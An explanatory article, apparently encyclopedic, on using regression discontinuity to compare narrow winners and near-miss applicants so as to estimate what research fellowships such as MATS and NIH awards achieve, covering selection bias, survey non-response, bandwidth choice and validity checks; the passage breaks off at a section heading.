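# Comparing admitted and near-miss applicants to estimate the effect of research fellowships

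## Why does a high alumni success rate not show that a fellowship worked?

A research fellowship pays a person to do research for a fixed term, usually early in their career. Some are essentially a salary, and the holder finds a laboratory and a topic. Others bring a cohort together for some weeks or months and also provide supervision, office space and peers. Most fellowships attract more applicants than they can take, and funders and organisers commonly defend them by pointing to what the alumni did next.

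People good enough to win a fellowship would often have done well without one. One way to estimate the fellowship's effect is to compare the last applicants a programme admitted with the first ones it turned away, whose prospects were nearly the same. Medical and scientific funders have made such comparisons the longest, but whether fellowships work has recently become a pressing question for newer programmes in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm.

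MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security, formerly ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) is a prominent research fellowship that publishes more about itself than most. According to MATS's *Summer 2026* page, that cohort was to have 120 fellows and 100 mentors, with mentoring from groups such as Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the non-profit Redwood Research. Fellows work full-time on a research project for 10 to 12 weeks and meet a mentor for at least an hour a week. Most also see a research manager, who helps them plan and deal with obstacles. For its winter 2027 cohort, MATS offers $6,400 a month, housing, meals, travel, and up to $16,000 a month of computing for technical projects. About 75% of fellows go on to a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and MATS is moving to three cohorts a year. Any effect of the fellowship is therefore the combined effect of training, money,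 contacts and a line on a CV.

In its call for summer 2026 applicants, MATS reported that about 80% of alumni now work directly in AI safety or security. To estimate the program's effect from this success rate, one needs to know how many of the same people would be working in the field if MATS had not admitted them.

### The counterfactual and the two parts of the gap

The outcome here is whether a person works in the field at a fixed date, say eighteen months after the admission decision, coded as 1 if she does and 0 if she does not. For each applicant, let Y₁ be the outcome if she takes part in the fellowship and Y₀ the outcome if she does not. Statisticians call Y₁ and Y₀ potential outcomes. Let D = 1 for applicants who became fellows and D = 0 for those the programme rejected.

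A fellowship's effect on one person is Y₁ − Y₀, her outcome with the fellowship minus her outcome without it. Nobody can observe both, because a person either takes part or does not. A fellow's Y₀ is her counterfactual, and it depends on what she would have done instead, such as taking a job, starting a doctorate or joining a rival programme.

Averages are more tractable. Write E(Y₁ | D = 1) for the average outcome of the fellows, which anyone can look up, and E(Y₀ | D = 0) for the average outcome of the rejected applicants, which takes more effort but is also a matter of record. The difference between them is the naive gap. Subtract and then add back E(Y₀ | D = 1), the rate at which the fellows would have succeeded anyway, and the gap splits in two:

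E(Y₁ | D = 1) − E(Y₀ | D = 0)
= { E(Y₁ | D = 1) − E(Y₀ | D = 1) } + { E(Y₀ | D = 1) − E(Y₀ | D = 0) }

The expression in the left-hand braces is the average effect of the fellowship on the fellows. The expression in the right-hand braces is selection bias, the part of the gap between fellows and non-fellows that would exist even if neither group had received the fellowship.

Suppose that 80% of a programme's fellows are in the field later, that 65% of them would have been there without the fellowship, and that 30% of rejected applicants are there. The gap between fellows and rejected applicants is 80 − 30 = 50 percentage points, but the fellowship's effect is only 80 − 65 = 15 points. The other 65 − 30 = 35 points are selection bias, because the applicants who were admitted were already more likely to end up in the field.

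No record contains the 65%, the share of fellows who would have succeeded without the fellowship. If that share were 30%, the whole 50-point gap between fellows and rejected applicants would be the fellowship's effect, and if it were 80%, the effect would be zero. In either case, an analyst who looked up every fellow and every rejected applicant would find the same success rates of 80% and 30%. Without further assumptions, an 80% success rate is compatible with any effect from +80 points (no fellow would have succeeded without the fellowship) to −20 points (all of them would have, and the fellowship prevented some from succeeding).

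Adjusting for what appears on a CV removes only part of the bias. MATS may use interviews, work tests, coding assessments, writing samples and references before it decides, so fellows and rejected applicants with the same degree from the same university will still differ in ways that the selectors saw and an outside analyst cannot. Selection can also bias the comparison against the programme. In its winter 2027 call, MATS wrote that it looks for talent that "traditional pipelines might overlook". A fellowship that chose mainly such people might admit applicants with worse prospects than those it rejected, and a simple comparison of the two groups would then understate its effect. But for a programme that admits a small share of its applicants and ranks them by research promise, it is reasonable to start by assuming that the comparison overstates the effect.

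### Two problems called cream-skimming

Cream-skimming means admitting people who were likely to succeed anyway. Critics of training programmes use the term for two different complaints.

One complaint is about measurement: if the programme picks people with high Y₀, who would have done well without the fellowship, a naive comparison with rejected applicants overstates its effect, as in the example above. This error can occur whether the true effect is large or small.

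The other complaint is that the programme itself may do little for the people it selects. If someone already had a 95% chance of entering the field, a fellowship can raise that chance by at most 5 percentage points. The better the selectors are at finding people who would succeed anyway, the less the fellowship can change this outcome, so its true effect can be small even when it is measured perfectly. Two invented programmes with equally successful rejected applicants show how the two complaints differ.

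| | Programme A | Programme B |
|---|---|---|
| Fellows in the field later | 80% | 60% |
| The same fellows, had they not taken part | 65% | 40% |
| Rejected applicants in the field later | 30% | 30% |
| Naive gap | 50 points | 30 points |
| Selection bias | 35 points | 10 points |
| Effect on fellows | 15 points | 20 points |

Programme A has the higher alumni success rate and the larger naive gap between fellows and non-fellows, but it helps its fellows less. A funder who ranked the two programmes by alumni success would choose the less effective one, and would also reward A's managers for selecting even more heavily next year for applicants who would succeed anyway.

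A better comparison group corrects the inflated gap but does not make the fellowship's small effect any larger. Comparing applicants just above and just below the admission line is one way to estimate the 15-point effect accurately. To increase that effect, a programme has to change whom it admits or what it offers them.

There is still a serious case for picking the strongest applicants. After its winter 2023–24 round, in which it accepted 15% of 429 applicants, MATS explained that it expects most of its impact to come from a small number of exceptional researchers, that mentors' time is its scarcest resource, and that it would rather risk rejecting a strong applicant than admit a weak one. On that view, whether someone works in the field is too crude a measure. A fellowship can't raise a gifted researcher's chance of entering the field if they were already certain to enter it, but three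 months with a good mentor may still make their work much better. The case for picking the strongest applicants therefore depends on whether the gain from a fellowship grows or shrinks with the fellow's ability. A high success rate can't settle this, because it would be high either way.

### How AI safety programmes report their results

In 2026 an evaluation specialist audited 17 AI safety talent programmes, including MATS, and posted the results on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. None of the 17 had published a comparison group of any kind, such as rejected applicants, matched controls or a randomised control group. Two gave a response rate for the survey behind their outcome claims, two set out methodological caveats next to the headline figure, and one published a full cost per outcome. None had fixed its measures of success before a cohort began. The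 auditor used AI tools to help with the search, then checked each figure against the live page.

Some programmes' claims are hard to use even as plain success rates. By the auditor's account, the training organisation BlueDot Impact reported that 25% of graduates land "impactful roles" within six months, without defining such a role or giving the number of graduates. LASR Labs, a London research programme, reported only in recruitment posts that 90% of its alumni went on to work in AI safety or security. Talos, a European policy fellowship, did give the numbers behind its 70% figure (58 of 83 alumni), but in an appeal for donations.

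The audit counted only what programmes publish, and they and their funders know more than that. One of MATS's two co-executive directors said in response that Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker in the field, had carried out several detailed investigations of MATS and never released them. ML4Good, which runs short training camps, responded by publishing an impact assessment it had previously used only in a funding application. The assessment included a response rate, a cost per outcome and caveats, but no comparison group, which ML4Good said it would aim to add for its next cohort. Private analysis may therefore be better than the public record, but outsiders cannot check whether any of it includes an estimate of Y₀.

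Independent counting does not solve the problem either. For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay collected profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships, including MATS, the governance programme GovAI and the Cambridge-based ERA. His preliminary estimate was that around 80% were still working in AI safety, close to MATS's own figure. He called the result only directional because he had worked quickly, using AI tools and his own judgement of what counted as AI safety, without a formal definition. His sample also includes only people who list the fellowship on LinkedIn. People who left for unrelated careers have less reason to list it, so the true share is probably lower.

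Clay found it encouraging that the average fellowship had a similar retention rate to MATS, but this similarity has more than one possible explanation. The nine programmes differ a good deal in length, purpose and the experience they expect. Their retention rates may be roughly the same because all of them work, or because they draw on the same pool of committed people. Distinguishing these explanations requires knowing what proportion of people would have entered the field without a given fellowship. Clay lists this question as the "Golden Egg" of the dataset, and he asked for collaborators to help answer it.

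He also found that 139 of the 647 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship, before or after the one he was tracking. This bears more directly on the counterfactual, because a fair number of fellows would have done another programme if they had missed this one. Statisticians call it substitution when rejected applicants get similar support elsewhere. Substitution lowers the measured effect of any single programme, even if fellowships as a whole have a large effect.

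### What alumni say about their own counterfactual

When programmes report what participants would have done without the programme, they rely on asking the participants. MATS has done this most openly. In early to mid 2024 it surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and 72 people, 46% of those eligible, responded. Of these, 78% described their current work as AI alignment research, meaning work to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. This included 49% who did it in a job or internship and 29% who did it independently.

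The survey found that 78% of respondents were doing alignment work, but 54% of alumni did not respond. If none of the non-respondents were doing alignment work, the share among all alumni would be 0.46 × 78%, or about 36%. If all of them were, it would be about 90%. The true share surely lies well inside this range, but the survey cannot narrow the range further. People who have left a field are also less likely to answer a survey about it.

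A later survey gives a rough idea of how strong that tendency is. In the third quarter of 2025, 123 alumni answered another questionnaire. MATS described the respondents as skewed towards engaged and successful alumni, and said the results should be read as an upper bound on the programme's impact. MATS broke down 106 of the respondents by cohort. Between 83% and 100% of the respondents in each cohort, and about 95% overall, reported working at an AI safety organisation, compared with MATS's figure of about 80% for its alumni generally. The 15-point difference is in the direction one would expect from voluntary response, but it is only suggestive, because the definitions differ and the categories in the 2025 data overlap heavily (most of the same people also count as working at a frontier AI company).

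Non-response distorts Y₁, the observable outcome. Y₀ can't be observed, so the 2024 survey relied on alumni's own judgement, and 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. (The share doing alignment work is also 78%, but the two figures are unrelated.) This result deserves less weight than it seems to, for several reasons.

The report gives only a combined figure, 78%, for people who answered "possibly" or "probably". Someone who thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the paper would not exist without MATS can honestly answer "possibly", so the share who thought MATS probably made the difference could be anywhere from nearly none to nearly all of the 78%.

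Only 68% of respondents had published alignment research during or since MATS. If the question went only to them, the 78% represents about 38 of roughly 157 alumni. The most common kind of publication was a post on LessWrong, a public forum.

When alumni are asked what a fellowship changed, the wording of the question matters most. Fellows at MATS work on projects that mentors propose or help to shape, so a particular paper would almost certainly not exist without the programme. Funders care about whether the same person would otherwise have written a different paper that year, or would be doing research now. An alumnus can be right that the paper depended on the programme even if they would have succeeded without it (Y₀ = 1).

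It is also hard for alumni to know what they would have done without the fellowship, and many of them feel grateful to the organisation asking. Even so, 8% said that MATS had contributed nothing to their progress in job applications, and one respondent found the experience slightly negative overall and said that it slowed their involvement in the field. Some of the positive testimony is specific enough to take seriously. One respondent wrote that "Apollo Research would counterfactually not exist without MATS", referring to an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. A founder is in a good position to know how a team came together, but it is harder for anyone to say what the same people would have founded or joined otherwise.

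In the 2025 survey, alumni most often said the programme helped by increasing their research or technical skill (32 respondents), followed by a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). MATS's commentary stresses connections and credentials over skill, which holds only if one adds those categories together. The distinction matters because skill adds to what a person can do, while a credential may mainly determine which of several capable people gets the job.

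Critics also cite the 2024 survey's finding that 30% of alumni would have taken part without a stipend. The 2026 auditor thought this was possibly the most significant finding in the report, reasoning that people willing to do a research fellowship unpaid are the most likely to have entered the field anyway. That inference is weaker than it looks, because willingness to go unpaid shows only that these alumni didn't need the stipend to attend. It doesn't measure how much they gained from the mentor, the office and the cohort, and people who would forgo several thousand dollars a month for these presumably think them valuable. MATS had asked alumni the same question before, and 35% said they would have come for free. When MATS followed up with some who gave low figures, they mentioned savings, jobs to go back to, and the free housing and food. MATS added that they were answering in hindsight,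 after learning what the programme was worth to them. Although the 30% figure is good evidence that the stipend could be lower, we can infer little from it about Y₀.

More direct evidence comes from what fellows said they would otherwise have been doing. MATS asked the 63 scholars of its winter 2023–24 cohort this at the start of the programme, before their results could influence their answers. The most common answers were independent alignment research without a mentor (24%), a job at a technology company outside alignment (21%), independent alignment research with a mentor (13%) and taking classes (13%). So up to 37% expected to spend that winter on alignment research even without MATS. One scholar would have been at the Astra Fellowship, a parallel programme in the same city, and another expected to do similar research "more independently and with less mentorship".

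These answers suggest that scholars would have had a middling success rate without the fellowship. A substantial minority expected to be doing alignment research anyway, and about a fifth expected to be in an ordinary technology job. But the answers cover only one winter. A software engineer who would have kept her job until spring might have moved into AI safety by the next autumn, and a scholar planning to do unmentored research might have run out of money and quit. Using the 37% figure to estimate E(Y₀ | D = 1) a year or two later would require knowing how people in each of these situations fare without a fellowship, and applicants whom MATS rejected are the natural source of that evidence.

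### Speeding people up

MATS disputes the standard as well as the evidence. In the exchange after the audit, MATS's co-executive director wrote that the programme's main goal is to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, and that it does not aim to be "entirely counterfactual" for getting them hired. He also argued that the strongest applicants would go somewhere better if they could, since MATS pays less and is less prestigious than a permanent job at a leading safety organisation.

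Most people who accept a MATS place probably have no better offer that month. But they might have had one a year later without MATS, and the 80% figure describes where alumni are years afterwards.

The argument that a fellowship speeds up entry into the field is stronger, and it changes what an evaluator should measure. Suppose someone would have entered the field 24 months after applying, but enters after 12 because of the fellowship. At month 18 she is in the field only because of the fellowship (Y₁ = 1, Y₀ = 0), so the effect is as large as it can be. At month 30 she would be in the field either way, so the effect is 0, although the fellowship has given her an extra year of work there. If the aim is to speed up entry, the natural outcome to measure is the time until a person's first role in the field. A programme that only brings careers forward could be well worth its cost while having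 no effect on whether people eventually enter.

A claim about speed is still a claim about a counterfactual, since "faster" means faster than the same person would otherwise have been. MATS's evidence for it again comes from alumni's own judgement. In its 2024 survey, 10% of alumni thought MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% by one to six months. The combined 24% is modest for an organisation whose chief purpose is acceleration. However, some of the 78% who thought their publication might not have happened at all may have considered the speed question irrelevant, which could have lowered the 24%. The speed question was also about publications, while MATS's stated goal concerns careers.

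About three quarters of MATS fellows stay on MATS funding for another 6 to 12 months after the main programme, so a count of who is "in the field" half a year after it ends would include many people MATS is still funding. A fair test of whether MATS gets people into the field sooner has to follow them past this extension and record when each first took a post that MATS does not pay for. It also needs the same date for comparable applicants who were rejected, which no AI safety programme in the 2026 audit had published.

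## How does a comparison at the admission cutoff work?

The psychologists Donald Thistlethwaite and Donald Campbell published the first comparison of people just above and just below a selection cutoff in a 1960 study of merit awards for students. Students received awards based on a test score, so the two could compare the later academic records of those who scored just high enough with those who scored slightly too low. In *Waiting for Life to Arrive*, a history of the method, Cook dates Campbell's invention of it to 1958.

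Statisticians call the method regression discontinuity because it estimates an effect from the jump in outcomes at the cutoff. It needs a selection score (the number or rank that decides who gets in), a cutoff (the score at which the decision changes from rejection to admission) and a treatment, which here is a place on the fellowship. Narrow winners are applicants who scored just above the cutoff and got in, and near-miss applicants are those who scored just below it and did not. The method can't be used for a programme that chooses people by discussion and keeps no scores, even if the programme tracks what its applicants did later.

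### What the comparison assumes

In a sharp design, every applicant at or above the cutoff gets a place and nobody below it does. Let X be the selection score and c the cutoff, with Y₁ and Y₀ an applicant's outcomes with and without the fellowship, as before. At each score x there is an average outcome without the fellowship, E(Y₀ | X = x), and an average outcome with it, E(Y₁ | X = x). Below the cutoff an analyst can observe only the curve for Y₀, and above it only the curve for Y₁. The cutoff is the one place where both curves are almost visible, so the method estimates the effect there:

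τ = E(Y₁ − Y₀ | X = c)

The comparison estimates the fellowship's average effect on applicants whose score is exactly at the cutoff. The effect may be different for applicants with much higher or lower scores.

The key assumption is that both curves are continuous at c. This means that, without the award, outcomes would not have jumped at the cutoff. The average outcome just below the cutoff is then a good estimate of what applicants just above it would have achieved without the award. Higher scores may still predict success. The assumption fails if something else changes at the same score, for instance because a university uses the same ranking to award its own stipends. It also fails if some applicants can choose which side of the cutoff they land on.

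Programme A from the previous section shows how the comparison removes selection bias. Suppose its applicants' scores are spread evenly from 30 to 100 and the cutoff is 70. Suppose also that an applicant at the cutoff has a 50% chance of entering the field without the fellowship, and that each additional point on the score raises that chance by one percentage point. The fellowship adds the same 15 percentage points for everyone.

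| Applicants compared | Winners in the field | Rejected applicants in the field | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 80% | 30% | 50 points |
| Within 10 points of the cutoff | 70% | 45% | 25 points |
| Within 4 points | 67% | 48% | 19 points |
| Within 2 points | 66% | 49% | 17 points |

Narrowing the band brings the gap closer to 15 points but leaves out most of the applicants. The gap is still too large at any width, because the winners in the band have higher scores than the near-miss applicants.

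### Fitting a line on each side

A regression can remove the remaining bias by accounting for the slope. The analyst keeps the applicants within some distance h of the cutoff, which is the bandwidth, and fits one straight line to those below the cutoff and another to those above it. The gap between the two lines at the cutoff is the estimate. Both lines fit into a single equation, in which T is 1 for applicants at or above the cutoff and 0 for the rest:

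Y = a + τT + b(X − c) + dT(X − c)

The predicted outcome at the cutoff without the fellowship is a, the slope below the cutoff is b, and the slope above it is b + d. The score is measured from the cutoff, as X − c, so τ is the gap at the cutoff rather than at a score of zero. The term with d lets the slopes differ, because a fellowship may help strong applicants more than weak ones. For Programme A, a band of 10 points gives τ = 15 after the lines correct for the slope, which had inflated the raw gap to 25.

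Most analysts also give more weight to applicants near the cutoff. With the usual triangular weights, an applicant exactly at the cutoff gets full weight, one halfway to the edge of the band gets half, and one at the edge gets none. Thistlethwaite and Campbell fitted straight lines to all their data. Later researchers tried flexible curves over the full range of scores, but these tend to fit badly at the ends of the data, and the data on each side end at the cutoff.

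*A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Cattaneo, Idrobo and Titiunik, 2019) uses Meyersson's study of Turkey's 1994 mayoral elections as an example. The units are 2,629 municipalities, the score is the Islamic party's margin of victory or defeat, and the cutoff is zero. The outcome is the share of women aged 15 to 20 who had finished high school by 2000. Across all municipalities, this share was lower where an Islamic mayor won, but the party's support was concentrated in places where fewer women finished school. Near the cutoff, the share was higher where an Islamic mayor won. Lines fitted to municipalities within about 17 percentage points of the cutoff reach it at 12.6% for narrow defeats and 15.7% for narrow victories, an estimated effect of 3.0 points.

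### Choosing the bandwidth

A wide band includes more applicants, so chance has less influence on the estimate. But the true relation between score and outcome is rarely a straight line, and over a wide band a straight line fits it less well and can miss the true height of the curve at the cutoff. A narrow band reduces this bias at the price of more noise. For a straight-line fit to n applicants, the expected squared error of the estimate is roughly

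B²h⁴ + V/(nh)

The term B²h⁴ is the squared bias, where B reflects how much the two curves bend near the cutoff. V/(nh) is the variance, where V is larger when outcomes are noisy or few applicants score near the cutoff. The bandwidth that minimises the total is

h = (V / (4B²n))^(1/5)

The exponent of one fifth means that the best bandwidth shrinks slowly as data accumulate, and halving it takes 32 times as many applicants. Software estimates B and V from the data and returns a bandwidth automatically, which removes one opportunity for a researcher to pick a convenient answer. The Turkish results differ noticeably with the rule used:

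| How the software chose the band | Bandwidth | Municipalities used | Estimate | Bias-corrected 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To make the interval as reliable as possible | 11.6 | 576 | 2.4 | −1.2 to 6.0 |
| To minimise the squared error | 17.2 | 795 | 3.0 | −0.3 to 6.3 |
| Same, without the default safeguard against very wide bands | 35.0 | 1,457 | 2.8 | 0.6 to 6.1 |

The estimates are similar, but only the one from the widest band has a confidence interval that excludes zero. A researcher who chose the rule after seeing the results could report either a statistically significant effect or an inconclusive one, so it is better to fix the rule in advance.

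### Why the intervals are bias-corrected

An ordinary 95% interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is valid only if the estimate is centred on the true effect. The formula for the best bandwidth allows some bias to reduce noise, so an ordinary interval around the resulting estimate will contain the true effect less than 95% of the time.

Calonico, Cattaneo and Titiunik proposed the standard remedy in 2014. The analyst estimates how much the curves bend near the cutoff, usually with a quadratic fit, and uses this to estimate the bias. The analyst then centres the interval on the original estimate minus the bias and increases the standard error to reflect the uncertainty in the bias estimate. In the Turkish example the estimated bias is only 0.04 points, but the standard error rises from 1.43 to 1.68. The interval changes from (0.2, 5.8) to (−0.3, 6.3), so the effect is no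 longer statistically significant at the 5% level. When comparing two fellowship studies, it helps to know which kind of interval each one reports.

Bias correction may not be worthwhile in small studies. Swartzentruber and Kaizar (2022), in *Small Study Regression Discontinuity Designs*, simulated 50,000 data sets for each combination of scenario and study size. Correction usually made the intervals much wider but only slightly more likely to contain the true effect. With fewer than about 60 observations near the cutoff, they recommend ordinary intervals with a fairly wide bandwidth, whose coverage was typically less than 5 percentage points below the intended 95%. When 95% coverage is essential, they recommend a third kind of interval, centred on the original estimate and wide enough to allow for the worst plausible bias. Most fellowships are small enough for this advice to apply, and it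 is easy to report both ordinary and corrected intervals.

### When the cutoff changes only the chance of admission

Selection is rarely sharp in practice, because some applicants above the cutoff decline their place and officials sometimes admit people below it. The design is then fuzzy, meaning that crossing the cutoff raises the chance of admission but does not determine it. The size of that increase is called the first stage.

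Suppose that 10% of applicants just below the cutoff become fellows and 70% of those just above it do, so the first stage is 60 points. Suppose also that the share later working in the field jumps by 9 points at the cutoff. Take 100 applicants right at the line. Ten would get in on either side, perhaps because a mentor asked for them by name, and 30 would not take part on either side, perhaps because they had accepted another job. The admission of the other 60 turns on which side they land. Moving all 100 from just below the line to just above it puts 9 more of them in the field. The cutoff makes no difference to the 40 whose admission was already settled, so all 9 must come from the 60:

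effect = jump in outcomes / jump in admission = 9 / 0.6 = 15 points

This is the average effect on applicants whose admission depended on the cutoff. It does not measure the effect on the ten who would have been admitted anyway.

The calculation assumes that nobody loses a place by scoring higher, and that crossing the line affects outcomes only through admission. The second assumption can fail, as it did in the SME Instrument, a European Union grant scheme for small firms. According to *The Causal Effects of R&D Grants* (Santoleri, Mina and colleagues, 2022), proposals needed at least 12 points out of 15 to be eligible, but the budget covered only a small share of eligible firms. About 7% of applicants won a grant, and roughly 36% passed the quality bar without winning one. Those firms received a certificate, the Seal of Excellence, meant to help them find money elsewhere. A fuzzy design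 at the 12-point line would therefore count any effect of the certificate as an effect of the grant. Santoleri and colleagues had only ranks, not scores, and compared the last winners with the first losers. A similar problem arises if a fellowship sends near-miss applicants an encouraging letter or passes their names to other programmes, but this helps people below the line, so the measured effect is too small.

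Dividing by the first stage also increases the standard error. The standard error of the effect is about 1.7 times that of the jump in outcomes when the first stage is 60 percentage points, and ten times when it is 10 points. With a first stage as small as 10 points, slight errors in measuring it can also change the estimate drastically. For a programme with a weak first stage, it may be more useful to report only the jump in outcomes, which is the effect of landing above the cutoff whether or not the applicant takes part.

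### Checking whether the comparison is valid

Researchers look for signs that outcomes would have jumped at the cutoff even without the award. They can't test this directly because they never see how narrow winners would have done without it.

The best-known sign of manipulation is bunching of scores at the cutoff. If a selector nudges favoured candidates from 69 to 70, too few applicants will have scores just below the line and too many just above it. In the Turkish data, 47 municipalities fell within 2 points below the cutoff and 53 within 2 points above, a split that would often arise by chance (p = 0.62). A more formal test, which compares the density of scores on the two sides, also found no clear sign of manipulation (p = 0.16). Such tests can miss tampering that leaves the totals unchanged, for example when a panel moves one candidate up and another down. They also don't work with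 ranks, because each rank always holds one applicant. Santoleri and colleagues therefore relied partly on the scheme's rules: four experts scored each proposal remotely without seeing one another's marks, and none of them knew how many grants there would be.

How a score was produced matters as much as its distribution. Cattaneo and colleagues give the example of a scholarship that depends on an exam grade which parents can appeal. If more involved parents appeal more successfully, their children will cluster just above the cutoff, and those children would probably have done better even without the scholarship. Using the grade from before the appeal avoids this problem. For a fellowship, the equivalent is to keep each reviewer's score from before the panel meets and treat later changes as part of a fuzzy design.

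Analysts also check balance by applying the same regression to things that happened before the award, such as an applicant's earlier publications, degree or previous fellowships. The award cannot have changed these, so they should not jump at the cutoff. In the Turkish example, none of nine earlier characteristics jumped significantly, but that can also happen when there is too little data to detect a jump. The estimated jump in the share of municipalities that already had an Islamic mayor in 1989 was 5 percentage points, with an interval from −8 to +23, so a large imbalance is still possible.

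Balance is also weak evidence against tampering if the characteristics are unrelated to selection. Santoleri and colleagues found no significant differences between winning and losing firms in traits such as age, assets and revenue, even when they included every applicant. That is reassuring, but it also suggests that these traits had little to do with how experts ranked the proposals, so comparing them could not have revealed much tampering at the cutoff. For a fellowship, the most useful characteristics to compare are those that predict later success, such as earlier research output.

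If an important characteristic jumps at the cutoff, adding it to the regression does not make the comparison valid, because unmeasured traits have probably jumped too. When earlier characteristics are balanced, adding them can make the estimate more precise. In the Turkish case, it shortened the interval by about 10%.

Analysts also look for jumps at false cutoffs, scores where nothing changed. To keep the real effect out of the test, they use only winners for false cutoffs above the real cutoff and only losers for those below it. Cattaneo and colleagues tried several false cutoffs in the Turkish data and found no significant jump at any of them. This is weak support, because most of the tests used only 80 to 200 municipalities. At a false cutoff of +3, the estimated jump was 3.8 points, larger than at the real cutoff, with an interval from −9 to 14.

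A final check is to drop the applicants closest to the cutoff, whose scores are the most likely to have been adjusted, and repeat the analysis. Excluding municipalities within half a point of the cutoff raised the Turkish estimate from 3.0 to 3.7, which does not suggest that a few manipulated cases produced the effect.

### Combining many panels

One selection round rarely has enough people near the cutoff, so researchers combine rounds. Because each panel has its own cutoff, they first subtract it from that panel's scores, which makes zero the cutoff everywhere. If one panel funds applicants who score at least 72 and another funds those who score at least 64, an applicant with 70 is at −2 on the first panel and +6 on the second. The regression also gives each panel its own baseline, known as a panel fixed effect, so that it compares applicants only with others whom the same panel judged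 in the same round. Without this, a generous panel in a field with good jobs could distort the estimate.

Santoleri and colleagues pooled 176 competitions held between 2014 and 2017, with 14,904 applications and 719 grants. They numbered firms outwards from the cutoff between winners and losers, then ran the regression on all firms, on those within ten places of the cutoff and on those within five. Each competition had only about four winners, so limiting the sample to ten places mostly removed losing firms. They also allowed for correlation between the outcomes of firms in the same competition, which usually widens the confidence intervals.

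Centring ranks on the cutoff loses some information. A firm that came fifth where four won and one that came 31st where 30 won are both one place below the cutoff, although their proposals may differ greatly in quality. Santoleri and colleagues, following an earlier study by Howell, adjusted for which fifth of its competition's ranking each firm was in. Researchers also need the original scores to tell whether the first loser trailed the last winner by 0.01 points or by a full point. Even scores need adjusting when one panel gives nearly everyone between 6 and 8 and another uses the whole scale. One way is to divide each score by the spread of that panel's scores.

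The pooled result is an average of the effects at many different cutoffs. If a fellowship raised its admission standard over time, combining its cohorts would mix the effect on applicants who barely met the old standard with the effect on those who barely met the new one.

### Treating a narrow band as a small lottery

Regression lines need data on both sides of the cutoff. In Swartzentruber and Kaizar's simulations, when only about ten observations lay near the cutoff, one standard rule for choosing the bandwidth gave no usable answer in more than one in six data sets. With about 20, all the rules nearly always worked. The total number of applicants is a poor guide, because a study with 140 applicants does much worse if few of them score near the cutoff. Coarse scores cause a related problem. If a panel scores in whole numbers from 1 to 10, the nearest rejected applicants are a full point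 below the nearest admitted ones, and the analyst cannot narrow the band any further.

The alternative is local randomisation, which treats admission within a narrow band around the cutoff as if a lottery had decided it. This assumes that chance determines which side of the cutoff each applicant in the band falls on, and that the score is related to the outcome only through admission. This is a stronger assumption than smoothness because it requires the curves relating outcome to score to be flat across the band.

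To choose the band, the analyst starts with a wide one and shrinks it until applicants' earlier characteristics are balanced, while keeping a minimum number of observations, often ten. An example in *A Guide to Regression Discontinuity Designs in Medical Applications* (2023) uses the widest band for which all the characteristics are balanced in it and in every narrower band, which leaves only 14 observations. *The Regression Discontinuity Design* (2019) explains that the usual large-sample formulas can fail with so few observations, and that an exact test is safer. The test assumes that the award made no difference to anyone, so each person's outcome would have been the same on either side of the cutoff. The analyst can then list every possible result of the lottery and count how many would produce a gap in outcomes at least as large as the real one.

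Suppose a fellowship has seven narrow winners and seven near-miss applicants in the band, and five of the winners and two of the near-miss applicants later work in the field. The gap is 43 percentage points. There are 3,432 ways to draw seven winners from 14 people, and 982 of them give a gap at least that large in either direction, so p = 0.29. If six winners and one near-miss applicant worked in the field, the gap would be 71 points. Only 100 of the draws give a gap this large or larger in either direction, so p would be 0.03. The test is valid with 14 people, but it can detect only very large effects.

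Local randomisation almost always produced an estimate in the simulations, even in the smallest studies, but the estimate was often misleading. In studies with about 27 observations near the cutoff, its 95% intervals contained the true effect less than 85% of the time in nearly half of the nine scenarios, mainly because the curves relating outcomes to scores were not flat. The same bias appears in the table for Programme A. The true effect there is 15 points, but a lottery analysis would on average find 17 points using applicants within 2 points of the cutoff, and 25 using those within 10. However, the simulated outcomes varied much less from person to person than a yes-or-no outcome such as entering a field. In a fellowship study, chance variation would probably be much larger than a bias of a couple of points, so the intervals would contain the true effect more often but would also be much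 wider.

When a fellowship has only a few applicants near its cutoff, treating admission there as a lottery may be the only usable method. The medical guide recommends reporting the result for only the observations closest to the cutoff as well as for any wider window. If the estimate grows steadily as the window widens, the score is probably affecting outcomes inside the window, which would make the lottery assumption wrong.

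## What did cutoff comparisons find for NIH fellowships and grants?

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest funder of biomedical research in the United States, scores applications numerically and keeps records of rejected applicants. It supports scientists from their first postdoctoral job to running a large laboratory, so researchers can study whether an award affects trainees more than established scientists.

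NIH's F32 fellowship pays a recent doctoral graduate a stipend for up to three years to work in a mentor's laboratory. The applicant writes the research proposal and finds the mentor. In 2008 an F32 cost NIH about $49,000 on average. K awards support early-career researchers who want to become independent investigators. Two of them, the K08 and K23, are for clinicians, who must spend at least 75% of full-time effort on supervised research and career development (Santoro and Peters, 2021, *K Awards*). The K01 is a similar award for research scientists. An R01 is NIH's standard grant for a specific research project. It lasts up to five years, pays for staff and equipment, and goes mostly to established scientists. The F32 is the closest of these to a fellowship such as MATS, although it lasts for years and supports one person at a time.

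### Scores and pay lines

Scientists from outside NIH judge each application on criteria such as the importance of the question and the quality of the investigator. Until 2009, each reviewer gave a score from 1 (best) to 5, and NIH multiplied the average by 100 to get a priority score between 100 and 500. Narrow winners therefore have scores just below the cutoff, and near-miss applicants have scores just above it. For R01s, NIH also ranks each application against others that the same review group scored recently, which protects applicants assigned to a harsh group. Review groups often leave the weakest half of research grant applications unscored.

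NIH has separate institutes for cancer, ageing and other subjects, each with its own budget. An institute first pays for grants it has already promised, then spreads the remaining money over three funding rounds a year. The score at which the money runs out is called the pay line. Nobody knows the pay line until the reviewers have finished, so an applicant or reviewer would find it hard to aim for a score just inside it.

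Institutes do not always follow the scores, so any cutoff design for F32 awards is fuzzy. Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training*, interviewed staff at four institutes about these awards. Programme officers read the reviewers' comments, considered the quality of the training site and the institute's priorities, and argued for their preferred candidates in a meeting. The director or a delegate made the final decision.

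### Reconstructing the cutoff

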